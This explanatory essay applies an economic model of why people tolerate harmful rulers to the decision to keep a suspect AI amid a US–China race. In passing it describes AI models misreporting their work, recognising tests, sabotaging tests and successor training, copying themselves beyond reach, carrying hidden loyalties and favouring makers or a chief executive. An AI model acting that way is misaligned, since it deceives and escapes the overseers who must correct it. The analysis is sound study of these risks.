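# Backing an untrustworthy AI for fear that a rival's would be worse

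## What does it mean to back an AI out of fear of a rival's?

Governments and companies are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence, and some of the people in charge of that work say they could lose control of it. People can usually stop using a product they distrust, but a competitor that gives up an AI it distrusts may leave the lead to a rival whose AI looks even worse. A nation, company or political camp may therefore keep supporting a system it does not trust for fear of what would replace it.

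US Vice President JD Vance came close to that position in May 2025, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. Vance was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He worried more about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots, a world without cybersecurity, and interference with communications in space. He had also read *AI 2027*, a paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Douthat had interviewed a few days earlier in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). *AI 2027* is a forecast written as fiction, in which an American company races a Chinese one while the American company's own AI works against its makers.

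Douthat then asked whether the US government would be capable of taking a pause if AI seemed to be "getting out of control in some way". He meant something short of Skynet, the machine that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. As he began to name the arms race as an obstacle, Vance interrupted to say that it was a good question. *AI #117*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the rest of the answer from the Times's edited transcript. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said, because if the United States paused, the People's Republic of China (PRC) might not. "And then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?" he asked.

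Vance did not say that the United States would carry on with an AI it was losing control of. thezvi took his answer as an opening bid, a willingness to pause if a pause were needed and China paused too, and found it much better than expected. The answer can also be read more pessimistically, because Douthat had described a case in which the danger was already showing, and the thought of China was enough to leave the vice president unsure. Vance did not pursue the question, and turned to the pope and his hope that the church would provide the moral leadership on AI that the American government was not equipped to give.

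Sixteen months later, reporters asked Vance a less hypothetical version of the question. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had just published a long essay urging the industry to slow down, and others were calling for a pause. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), Vance said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly". He did not endorse a pause, and he pointed to China's "long-term AI race against the United States". Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that the House speaker and the Treasury secretary also brought up China that week.

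### Who is competing, and what could go wrong

A *faction* is a nation, company or political camp that acts as one party in a rivalry with others. In Vance's answer the factions are the United States and China. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are factions too, and an engineer can belong to a company that competes with OpenAI and to a country that OpenAI helps compete with China. "Acts as one party" is always a simplification, because when a vice president says "we", he includes many people who would have chosen differently. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in September 2026 some members of Congress wanted to move quickly on AI legislation, while others feared that too much of it would hold back growth.

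A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that neither its makers nor its users intended. For example, a programming assistant trained to make software pass its tests might learn to delete the tests. An AI that helps a swindler as asked is not misaligned in this sense, however bad the result, because the swindler intended it.

A *suspect AI* is one whose backers have reason to think it may be misaligned but no proof. Suppose a company's engineers catch a new model giving a false account of its work in three tests out of several hundred. The model may have a goal they don't know about, or those three tests may be faulty. The word "suspect" describes what the backers know, so a suspect AI can turn out to be sound, and a misaligned AI that has raised no doubts is not suspect. This makes it hard for a faction to decide whether to drop a suspect AI. If the AI is sound, dropping it gives up the faction's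 lead for nothing, but if it is misaligned and the faction keeps it, there may not be another chance to drop it.

*Loss of control* is an outcome in which no human faction can correct or stop an AI. This would happen, for example, if an AI copied itself onto machines in forty countries faster than anyone could find the copies and switch them off. If a company cannot stop its own AI but the government can still cut the power to the building, humans are still in control.

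A Chinese victory is a different danger from losing control of the AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build an AI far more capable than people: the other side may overtake, the competition may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from older arms races, but losing control to the weapon is new. A state that won decisively with such an AI could set itself above all other states and become the world's first ruler. They write that an AI that escaped control might take that position itself.

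The exchange in Rome looks slightly odd in light of that distinction, because Douthat asked about an AI that gets out of control and Vance answered by talking about one that Beijing controls. Douthat had brought up the arms race himself, so Vance was only partly responsible for the shift. But to get from one case to the other, Vance would have had to compare them and ask why the Chinese could control an AI that Americans could not.

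### Distrusting the AI and distrusting whoever controls it

A faction may be tolerating an AI that nobody controls, or a developer or leader who controls the AI and might abuse it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named both dangers in a statement that Sunil quotes. He wrote that humanity could "lose control of the future to AI", which he called unacceptable. He also feared a very powerful AI "used by one person or company to impress their worldview onto everyone else". Avoiding both, he wrote, "requires walking a narrow middle path". Altman runs one of the few companies that could gain that kind of power, which is a reason to take his admission seriously and also a reason not to rely on him to avoid both dangers.

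The path is narrow because reducing one risk can increase the other. Better methods of making an AI do what its operators want lower the chance that it will obey nobody, but they also make it carry out a bad operator's orders more faithfully. Spreading powerful AI among many developers keeps any one of them from dominating the rest, but it also creates more places where somebody might lose control.

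A rough way to tell distrust of the developer from distrust of the AI is to ask whether the worry would go away if people of excellent character and equal skill replaced those in charge. If it would, the worry was about the developer; otherwise, it was about the AI. The test is less clear when the complaint is carelessness. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and explained why on social media, accused AI companies of gambling with ordinary people's lives and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". He blames the companies, but the danger he describes comes from the AI itself. The two worries are connected because a developer's recklessness is one of the better reasons to suspect its AI.

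In Washington in September 2026, the louder suspicion was of developers. Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation, which looked to him like a Trojan horse. He did not name the companies, as IANS noted, or say what he thought they hoped to gain. President Donald Trump wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things, and that Amodei was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

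Neither man suggested that the country do without these companies' AI. In the same conversation with reporters, Vance wanted the United States to "stay ahead of the curve". This is support for developers one does not trust, partly because of a rival. It is a mild case, because suspecting a company's motives for lobbying is much less serious than believing it would use an AI against the public, and because American AI as a whole is not a single system that anyone could remove.

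### Backing and racing

*Backing* an AI here means refusing to remove it when it is already under suspicion. Racing means choosing how fast to build and deploy AI, and how much testing to skip. A faction can do either without the other. For example, a company is racing without backing anything if it scraps a suspect model and puts all its effort into the successor. A ministry that keeps a suspect model running for years without improving it, because neighbouring countries have one too, is backing that model without racing.

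The Pentagon has argued for speed about as bluntly as anyone. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), until recently the Department of Defense, told its senior leaders and commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that they must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials were to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Pete Hegseth, the secretary, wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, monthly figures on how quickly the main projects were moving, and a board that could waive any requirement not in a statute.

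That is racing, since Hegseth was not defending a particular AI against evidence of misalignment. He also left "imperfect alignment" undefined, and it could mean anything from clumsy answers to hidden goals. But racing could lead a department to backing. Hurried testing means that more of the systems in service have been neither cleared nor found untrustworthy, and staff build their plans around them. If someone then reports a worrying result, the department has already said in writing that delay is the greater risk, and can cite that as a reason to keep using the system.

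One of Hegseth's orders, by contrast, would make it easier to drop a suspect AI. He required contractors to build their systems so that the military can replace components at commercial speed. If the military can swap one American model for another within weeks, it doesn't need to keep a suspect one, provided the other is any better. Dropping the suspect model is much harder if every domestic substitute has the same suspected flaw, or if the only comparable AI belongs to the enemy.

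Backing can also lead to racing. A company that keeps a suspect AI because a competitor is two months behind has a strong reason to widen its lead, and the quickest way to do that is to have the suspect AI write code and design experiments for its successor. Each month of this gives the company more to lose by stopping. Douthat's question in Rome covered both choices, since a government that pressed on at full speed while its AI seemed to be getting out of control would be racing and backing at once.

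### What one would need to know

Anyone who has to make such a choice, or live with the consequences, will want to know whether the fear is justified, whether an AI could exploit the fear, and what would end it.

Whether such backing is justified depends largely on the two questions Vance raised: whether China would go on alone, and whether life under a Chinese-run AI would be worse than life with an American one that obeys nobody. Evidence can bear on both, and a faction can be wrong about either. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, an American pause would be less dangerous than Vance feared, at least for now. They also warn that American racing could provoke the competitor it is meant to beat.

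If a suspect AI stays in service because its backers fear a rival's AI, it benefits from that fear whether or not it has plans of its own. If it is misaligned and its backers also rely on it to estimate the rival's progress, it could exploit their fear by exaggerating that progress.

Since long before computers, people have supported harmful rulers because removing them might bring a rival's ruler to power. This motive can be called *fear of replacement*, and economists have formally modeled how much it lets a ruler get away with. For AI, thezvi took Vance's answer to mean that the way out is a pause that China joins, which would require each government to believe the other. The Chinese experts whom Qi quoted in September 2026 thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and the Americans who refused both wanted to contain China. Experts quoted in a state newspaper are not the Chinese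 government, but if officials in Beijing share their view, those officials would see an American offer to pause as another move in the race.

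## Why would people support a ruler who harms them?

By some estimates, several African rulers after independence amassed personal fortunes as large as their countries' foreign debts. Many of their regimes were weak and needed the active support of much of the population. They often got it from poor people of the ruler's own ethnic group, whom he was also robbing. In *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies*, the economist Gerard Padró i Miquel (2007) attributed this loyalty to what he called the politics of fear. He argued that supporters tolerate a thief from their own group because a thief from another group would take even more from them. A working paper with the same title (Padró i Miquel, 2006) contains the full mathematics.

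### Two groups and one leader

Two groups, A and B, share a country. Time is divided into periods, which can be thought of as years, and the leader always comes from one of the two groups. He cares only about the money he can take for himself, not about his own group. Each group has an endless supply of would-be leaders exactly like him.

At the start of each period, the leader announces how much he will tax each group and what favours he will hand out. His own group then decides whether to support him. If it does, he carries out his plan, and the group keeps power into the next period with probability k, since the other group may still remove him. If his group refuses, he falls at once, nobody pays taxes or receives favours for the rest of that period, and a struggle over who succeeds him follows. The next leader comes from the same group with probability r, and from the other group otherwise.

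In this model, removing a leader therefore always works and hurts nobody. The trouble comes afterwards, because Padró i Miquel assumes that r is smaller than k. He had in mind countries where politicians ignored the written rules of succession and a regime depended on its leader's personal ties.

The leader treats the excluded group worse than his own. The state has too few competent officials to collect an income tax, so it taxes activities, such as growing coffee or rice. If the tax on coffee is too high, coffee farmers can switch to rice, but they lose what they invested in their trees. A leader whose own people grow rice can therefore tax coffee more heavily than rice, by as much as switching would cost the coffee farmers. He gives the excluded group no government jobs or other favours, because pleasing them would not help him stay in office.

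### How much harm will supporters accept?

Suppose the members of group A are deciding whether to keep a leader who takes more from them than he gives back. The difference is the net harm. If they oust him, they escape the harm for one period, but their chance of holding power in the next period falls from k to r. They will keep him as long as

net harm ≤ δ(k − r)(V_own − V_rival)

This is the *support condition*. The weight on the future, δ, lies between 0 and 1, and a gain in the next period counts δ times as much as the same gain now. The *removal cost*, k − r, is the fall in the group's chance of staying in power if it drops its leader. V_own is the total a member of the group can expect from the next period onward if that period begins under a leader from their own group. V_rival is the same total if the period begins under a leader from the other group. Both totals allow for the chance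 that power changes hands again later. The difference between them is the *value gap*.

The terms on the right are multiplied together, so supporters accept net harm only if the removal cost and the value gap are both positive. If A could replace its leader without weakening its hold on power, it would accept no net harm, however terrible the rival. It would also accept none if the rival treated everybody alike. When both terms are positive, a leader who wants as much money as possible takes exactly the amount that leaves his supporters indifferent between keeping him and removing him.

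Rivalry among politicians of the same group does not reduce the theft. If A ousts its leader in search of a more honest one among its own people, whoever follows will face the same support condition and take just as much. A gains only one period without the ousted leader.

The leader of group B would like to promise A's members that he will treat them well, since they would then have less reason to defend their own leader, but they have no reason to believe him. Once in office, he would need only B's support, so he could tax A heavily without risking his position, and no court or parliament could hold him to his word. In the model, A's members can foresee exactly how he would behave, whereas people are far less able to predict how a rival's AI would behave.

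### An example with numbers

This example leaves out the favours for now, so the net harm is just the tax that supporters pay. The numbers are invented. For both groups, δ = 0.9, k = 0.9 and r = 0.5, and a leader takes one unit (say, a week's wages) more per period from the excluded group than from his own.

Being in power is then worth 1 to group A in the current period. It also raises A's chance of being in power in the next period to 0.9, compared with 0.1 if B holds power now. The difference is 0.8, which is worth 0.72 after discounting by 0.9. The period after that adds 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52, and so on. The value gap is the sum of this series, 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.57.

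The removal cost is 0.4, so A will tolerate a harm of 0.9 × 0.4 × 3.57, or 1.29 per period. Its leader takes 1.29 from each of his supporters and 2.29 from each member of B. If B came to power, its leader would take 1.29 from each member of B and 2.29 from each member of A. A's members therefore lose more to their own leader than the 1 per period they save by having him in office, but they still don't gain by removing him. Ousting him would save them 1.29 once, but it could start a long spell under B.

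Now suppose succession becomes safer for both groups, and r rises to 0.8. The removal cost falls to 0.1 and the tolerated harm to 0.32. The value gap is still 3.57, because a leader still takes 1 more from the excluded group than from his own. But B's leader would now take only 1.32 from A instead of 2.29, because his own supporters would also tolerate less.

A firmer grip on power instead increases the harm that supporters will tolerate. If r stays at 0.5 and k rises to 0.95 for both groups, the tolerated harm rises to 2.13, because supporters lose more by dropping their leader and a spell under the rival lasts longer.

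### Amplification

In a variation on the original example, only one number changes. Group B's farmers have planted coffee, so a leader from A can now take 2 more from them than from his own people, instead of 1. A leader from B could still take only 1 more from A than from B, yet the harm that A tolerates from its own leader rises from 1.29 to 1.75.

The reason is that B's members now have more to fear from a leader of group A, so they let their own leader take more from them whenever he is in power. He can then take more from A's members as well. Their option of switching to B's line of work had limited how much he could tax them, but he now taxes that work more heavily. A's members therefore have more to fear from a B leader, which lets A's leader take more from them.

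Each group's limit then raises the other's. If A's leader went on taking 1.29 from his supporters, the harm that B tolerates would rise from 1.29 to 1.85. With B's leader taking that much, A's limit would rise to 1.60. A's leader can then tax B more, which raises B's limit to 2.03 and A's to 1.70. The steps get smaller and end at 2.11 for B and 1.75 for A. In this process, called *amplification*, a worse alternative on one side lets the other side's ruler take more from his own supporters. Padró i Miquel derives it for any trait that makes either group easier to exploit, and for the removal costs. For example, if B's hold on power comes to depend more on its particular leader, A's leader can steal more from A.

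### What leaders do with the fear

Favours to the ruler's supporters make matters worse. Suppose that group A is 40 percent of the population, and its leader gives each member a favour worth 1, such as a safe government job. He can then raise their taxes by 1 without losing their support. He can also raise group B's taxes by 1, even though B gets no favours, because its members have no way to pay less. He collects the extra tax from everybody but pays for favours to only 40 percent. He therefore gains by spending on favours until the last shilling is worth only 0.40 to the person who receives it, and he wastes more if his group is smaller.

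A leader can also try to widen the value gap. In one extension of the model, he oppresses the excluded group in his own group's name, so that his supporters fear its revenge. This gives them a reason to defend him even if they get none of the spoils. In another extension, he spends too little on roads and schools, which would outlast his rule, and favors salaries that would stop if he lost power.

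Threatening the ruler with worse punishment would not help his supporters, because the worst they can do is remove him, and he already faces that threat. Padró i Miquel finds that the two groups can do better if they cooperate and care enough about the future. Each would have to oust its own leader as soon as he exploited anyone, including members of the other group. If either group failed to do so even once, both would go back to supporting leaders who exploit them. A's members would have to trust B to oust a leader who was robbing only A.

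### Kenya in 1978

Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, was a Kikuyu. His vice president, Daniel arap Moi, was a Kalenjin. Under the constitution, Moi would take over when Kenyatta died, until an election was held within ninety days. *Political Succession in Kenya* (Ahluwalia, 1985) describes how members of Kenyatta's family and an association of the Kikuyu and two related peoples tried to change that rule in 1976. Charles Njonjo, the attorney general, insisted on keeping it, and Kenyatta refused their request.

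Kenyatta died of natural causes in August 1978. Moi succeeded him, won the presidency unopposed in October and at first kept all of Kenyatta's ministers, though not always in the same posts. His new vice president, Mwai Kibaki, was a Kikuyu. These appointments were reassuring, but in 1980 Moi banned the ethnic welfare societies, which had long served as a springboard for political candidates, according to Widner's *The Rise of a Party-State in Kenya* (1993). After members of the air force attempted a coup in 1982, he put Kalenjin loyalists in charge of the army, the police and the state companies.

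Road spending is one measure of what was at stake. *The Value of Democracy* (Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues, 2015) compares each district's share of national road spending with its share of the population, so a score of 1 means average spending per person. Kalenjin districts went from about 0.5 before 1978 to nearly 3 afterwards. Kikuyu districts, which had received more than double the average under Kenyatta's one-party rule, fell back toward 1.

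Padró i Miquel cites this succession as an example of a change of leader altering the standing of whole ethnic groups. It supports his assumptions that a group can lose power along with its leader and that it can lose a lot as a result. But Kenyatta's supporters never had to choose whether to oust him, so the case cannot show that they tolerated harm out of fear. The politicians who wanted to change the constitution clearly did not want Moi, but they were also protecting their own positions, and their behaviour does not show what an ordinary Kikuyu farmer would have tolerated. The roads also fit the model imperfectly. They are an odd favour for such a leader to choose, because they would outlast him, and the Kikuyu districts were hardly excluded after 1978, when they fell to about the national average.

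Moi legalized opposition parties in the early 1990s and stayed in office until 2002. Over that time the Kalenjin districts' advantage gradually shrank, and Burgess and colleagues found no significant favouritism in Kenya's democratic periods as a whole. They credit a freer press and a more active parliament and judiciary, which made it harder for a president to favour his own group. Such limits narrow the value gap, because people have less to fear from a rival who must share public money.

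### What the model leaves out

In the model, no leader uses force against his own group, and its members can easily act together. Padró i Miquel left out these complications to explain why people would support a leader who steals from them even when they could easily remove him. He points out that if supporters found it hard to organize, their leader could steal even more. In real cases, people may also obey a ruler because they fear the police or because nobody wants to be the first to protest. Outsiders can mistake either for loyalty, so a harmful ruler's apparent support does not show that people back him for fear of who would replace him.

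*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) attributes the survival of exploitative rulers mainly to the difficulty of acting together. In its model, people must cooperate to depose a ruler who exploits them all, and he can block a revolt by bribing one of the groups whose help it needs. In the politics of fear, the ruler's own group could depose him without anyone's help, but it holds back because of who might come next. A safer succession would directly reduce that fear, but it would do little about a bribe.

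In Padró i Miquel's model, the excluded group always tries to unseat the leader and never gets anything from him. Padró i Miquel acknowledges that this leaves out rulers whose own group is too small to keep them in power and who must also pay off the opposition. Such rulers may be common. In *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015) studied the ethnicity of cabinet ministers since independence and found that ruling coalitions were surprisingly large. Ethnic groups held posts roughly in proportion to their numbers, even in the most powerful ministries. If a group can expect a fair share of the cabinet under a rival president, it has less to fear from him and less reason to tolerate theft by its own leader. However, a seat in the cabinet may not bring much money. In Kenya, Burgess and colleagues found that a district got more roads if it shared the president's ethnicity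 or, to a lesser extent, the vice president's, but not if it shared another minister's.

The model's two groups need not be ethnic. Padró i Miquel thought that even in a stable democracy a voter might forgive a bad candidate to keep the other party out, though strong institutions would limit the damage.

Indian villages offer a more direct test of the mechanism than Kenya does, because some reserve political office for members of one group, usually a disadvantaged one. Voters there can remove a bad leader without letting another group take the post, so removing one should do them little harm. In *Reservations and the Politics of Fear*, Anderson and Francois worked out that such a rule should improve government unless the favoured group is extremely strong or extremely weak. They found that pattern when they measured the quality of government in rural villages.

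## What changes when the ruler is an AI?

A group that keeps a thieving ruler suffers losses every year and can see how large they are. A faction that keeps a suspect AI may lose nothing for years, and may benefit greatly from the AI's work, but it accepts a risk that the AI is misaligned and that people will lose control of it. Applying Padró i Miquel's model to AI requires replacing the net harm in the support condition with this risk.

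The other terms need less adjustment. The group becomes a faction, such as a country or a company, and being in power becomes having the most capable AI. The faction's chance of staying ahead is k if it keeps the suspect AI and r if it switches to a replacement, which might be an older model or one it has yet to build. The value gap is how much better off the faction expects to be under its own side's AI than under the rival's. The removal cost now comes from the time the faction loses by scrapping its best model while the rival carries on, rather than from the risk of losing a succession struggle after ousting a ruler.

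### How much risk would a faction accept?

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. It treats the choice as a single decision with three possible outcomes. The faction assigns a value of 1 to its side winning with an AI that stays under control. It assigns 0 to loss of control, whichever side's AI escapes, and v to life under a rival's controlled AI, where v is between 0 and 1.

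The faction's own AI has probability p of being misaligned, and the rival's has probability q. If a misaligned AI takes the lead, people lose control. To simplify the calculation, we also assume that keeping the suspect AI guarantees the lead (k = 1) and that any replacement is safe.

Keeping the AI is then worth 1 − p. If the faction drops it, the faction still wins with chance r. Otherwise the rival wins, which is worth v if the rival's AI is under control and nothing if it is not. The faction therefore keeps its AI if

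1 − p > r + (1 − r)(1 − q)v

The same condition can be written as p < (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − q)v), which has the form of the support condition. The left side is the risk, and the right side is the removal cost, 1 − r, multiplied by the value gap, 1 − (1 − q)v, between a safe AI of one's own and whatever the rival has.

| Chance of staying ahead with a replacement (r) | Worth of life under the rival's controlled AI (v) | Chance that the rival's AI is misaligned (q) | Highest risk the faction accepts (p) |
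|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 17% |

With the numbers in the top row, the faction would keep an AI that it thought slightly more likely than not to be misaligned. This is sensible by its own estimates, because dropping the AI is worth only 0.49. If the rival's AI looks much safer, with q at 0.1, the risk at which the faction would drop its own AI falls only to 44 percent, since life under the rival's AI would still be worth little. If the faction also thought such a life tolerable, with v at 0.8, it would drop its own AI once the risk passed 17 percent. A faction that thought no better of the rival than in the top row would do the same if it had a replacement good enough to give it an 80 percent chance of staying ahead.

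A lot depends on v, and it is easy to set it too low. Someone who sets v at 0.3 considers certain life under the rival's AI no better than a gamble with a 30 percent chance of victory and a 70 percent chance of losing control. If losing control could mean that everybody dies, that is an extreme preference. Vance's word "enslaved" suggests a low v, but he was not comparing that outcome with anything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the choice between racing and a moratorium, also treats how bad it would be to lose control as the key variable.

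Relaxing the two simplifying assumptions moves the limit in opposite directions. If the suspect AI has only an 80 percent chance of keeping the lead, and does no harm when it falls behind, the limit in the top row drops from 51 to 42.5 percent. But if the replacement has a one in five chance of being misaligned, the limit rises to 59 percent. The assumption that the replacement is safe may be the less realistic of the two. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, write that the leading companies cannot guarantee that their AI agents are aligned. A company that drops one suspect model may therefore have only other suspect models to replace it with.

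### Amplification between AIs

If the rival's AI is less trustworthy, losing is worse, so a faction will tolerate more risk from its own AI. The effect is larger when v is higher. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 7 percentage points to the limit when v is 0.3, but 19 points when v is 0.8, from 17 to 36 percent. People who could live with the rival's government therefore have the most reason to care whether it can control its AI.

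Each faction's tolerance for risk can then raise the other's. Suppose two factions both have r at 0.4 and v at 0.8. If A thought B's AI was perfectly safe, it would accept a risk of up to 12 percent from its own. If A then ran an AI that risky, B would accept up to 18 percent. A's limit would rise to about 21 percent in response, and both limits would eventually settle at 23 percent, nearly double A's original limit, even if neither faction became more hostile.

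In the politics of fear, rulers take as much as their supporters will tolerate because they keep whatever they take. An AI does not choose its probability of being misaligned, p, so nothing automatically raises p to the most that backers will tolerate. But developers could skip tests to save time, raising p as far as their backers would let them.

If both sides train their models in much the same way, a worrying test result in one country is evidence that the rival's AI is dangerous too, and so is a reason to raise q as well as p. A faction that learns its own AI is more dangerous than it had thought could therefore become willing to tolerate more danger from it, because the rival's AI would also look worse.

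### Would a misaligned AI favour its backers?

The corrupt ruler in Padró i Miquel's model treats his own ethnic group better than everyone else because he will need its support again. The model assumes that people cannot easily change their ethnic group and that a ruler can credibly promise to keep relying on the same one. Nothing comparable ties a misaligned AI to the country that built it. The AI depends on its backers only while they can switch it off, and after that it may have no more reason to treat them well than it has to treat their enemies well.

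Rendall and colleagues warn that the AI itself could win a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses this danger to argue against racing. An AI worth racing for would have to be strong enough to overpower a superpower's armed forces, so it would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it.

The value gap between one's own misaligned AI and the rival's may therefore be an illusion. The calculation above allows for that by giving loss of control a value of 0 in both cases, but real backers might value the two outcomes differently. Their own AI speaks their language and has worked alongside them for years, so they may feel that it would still be theirs even if it stopped obeying them. A faction that made this mistake and expected to keep half the value of victory if its own AI escaped would never drop it in the top row of the table, however high p was, because 0.5 is still more than 0.49.

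The backers might try to get the AI to promise them a share, but the promise would be hard to trust. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard theory of how states bargain to conflicts between people and AI. He argues that people have little reason to trust a deal with an AI that is growing stronger, because it can later take back whatever it concedes today. A bargain over an off switch is especially unstable, because the side that gives way also loses the power to enforce the rest of the bargain. The backers could no more believe their own AI's promises than A's members could believe those of B's leader in the divided country.

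Still, a misaligned AI might not be equally bad for everyone. Its training could leave it somewhat partial to its makers, and existing models show faint signs of this. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on the other companies. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a measure where 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned the others.

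That is a real bias, but it isn't enough reason to expect good treatment. A model gives up nothing by playing down a billing dispute. The experiment also measured favorable treatment of a company, whereas an AI's backers may be a whole country.

### Guessing at an AI's goals

Everyone in the divided country knows that the ruler wants money and can work out what he will do to get it, but the backers of a suspect AI have to guess what it wants and will do. Goldstein points out that modern AI systems develop strategies in training that no programmer wrote, and that they can behave unexpectedly outside test conditions.

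Testing helps less than one would hope, because a pass should hardly lower p if a misaligned model would probably have passed too. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour accordingly, and that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

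Suppose half of a company's engineers put p at 20 percent and the other half at 60. With a limit of 51 percent, the first group should want to keep the AI and the second should want to drop it, even if they all agree about the rival. A manager who averages the two estimates gets 40 percent and keeps the AI, but the formula doesn't help determine which engineers are right.

Supporters of a thieving ruler can also notice if he takes more than they expected and reconsider their support the next year. An AI that hides its goals might do no visible harm until it was too late to remove it, so years of good service are weaker evidence about an AI than about a politician.

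### No next round

A faction that loses control of an AI may never regain power, whereas a group that loses power in Padró i Miquel's model can win it back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models a permanent loss, in which a disaster ends the profits of all competing firms for good.

Risks of this kind also accumulate differently from taxes. Suppose a faction accepts a 10 percent risk of losing control with each of five successive models. Each risk is far below a limit of 51 percent, but if the risks are independent, the faction has a 41 percent chance of losing control at some point.

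Permanence makes a rival's victory more frightening too. In the earlier example of the two groups of farmers, each group had a 90 percent chance of keeping power from one year to the next as long as it stood by its leader, and each tolerated a harm of 1.29 a year. If standing by him guaranteed power forever, they would tolerate 4.5. A faction is in much the same position if it believes that the first country with a very powerful AI will dominate the world permanently. It has more reason to fear both dropping its AI and misjudging it.

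The two groups could escape their situation by agreeing to oust any leader who exploited anyone, but such a pact is harder to sustain when the ruler is an AI. The threat of returning to the old misery held the pact together, and that threat works only if it can be carried out later. Once an AI has escaped, or one country has won for good, nobody can punish a faction for breaking the pact. Threats can still work while the factions are developing models that they can remove, so they would have to establish any bargain during that period.

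### When removal stops working

The ruler's supporters can depose him whenever they are willing to risk what follows, but an AI's backers could lose this option gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to describe how AI companies are turning over AI development to AI agents, starting with the work itself and moving on to reviewing it and making decisions.

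Agents reportedly write more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adopts. The share of the company's AI research and development that agents lead rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent between February and August 2026. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide what to release.

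This dependence lowers r well before removal becomes impossible. If a company's staff can no longer do the work without the suspect AI, its chance of staying ahead with a replacement might fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The limit in the top row of the table would then rise from 51 to 76.5 percent. A company that delays its decision to gather better evidence may end up needing much more evidence than it did when it began to wait.

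A misaligned agent could also interfere with its own replacement. Pistillo and colleagues describe a cycle in which such an agent influences the next model's training, or sabotages the tests meant to catch its flaws, so that each generation passes its misalignment to a more capable one. If the replacement were as likely to be misaligned as the original, the faction would gain nothing by switching, and the limit would reach 85 percent. Dropping its AI would then be better for the faction only if it preferred to let the rival win.

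Once nobody can remove the AI, the support condition no longer applies. The AI would stay in service whatever its backers thought of it, just as people may obey a ruler they don't support because they fear his police.

### A developer who controls the AI

The original model fits much better if the AI instead does exactly what its owner wants, and the worry is about the owner. The value gap can be real in this case because a company chief or a president has ambitions that other people recognise, and a controlled AI can favour its owner's group by giving one country's army better weapons or one party better propaganda.

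In the calculation, the backers now face a certain loss instead of a risk. Suppose the developer would keep so much power for himself that his victory was worth only w to them. With the numbers in the top row and an honest developer ready to replace him, they would support him if w was above 0.49. If they expected any successor to be just as greedy, as Padró i Miquel assumes of rulers, they would support him if w was above 0.15, the value they expect from a rival's victory.

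But an AI that serves its owner does not necessarily serve the people who back that owner. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models, several of them small and already outdated, advise a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. They told the models that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached a target. The instructions always asked for objective advice, but the model reported to the chief executive in some versions and to the board or an outside auditor in others.

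Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the investment when the company was about to miss the target than when it was on course to meet it. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. The difference between these increases is small and statistically borderline, and three of the eight models did not favour the chief executive's bonus at all. Where the effect appeared, it helped the chief executive at the expense of the company's long-term value. A country that supports an AI developer for fear of a foreign one could end up in the company's position.

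Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what an owner could do with AI far more capable than today's. They warn of systems that openly obey one leader, and of systems with hidden loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while working for a few people. An executive could order an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, eventually including models used by armed forces. In one of their fictional scenarios, the head of an American government AI project does this, then orders combat robots to surround the White House.

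The people who backed that project would have believed they were supporting their own side's AI against a foreign one, but in the model's terms they were the excluded group all along. The AI would not be misaligned in the sense used here, because one of its makers intended the loyalty. Nor would there be a loss of control while he could still direct it, though this distinction might matter little to everyone else.

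A loyalty can also arise by accident. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 was looking up the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train models with simple hidden loyalties that auditors miss if they see only the models' answers. Such loyalties may still be easier to find than other hidden goals, because they must benefit somebody in particular and auditors can test for likely beneficiaries.

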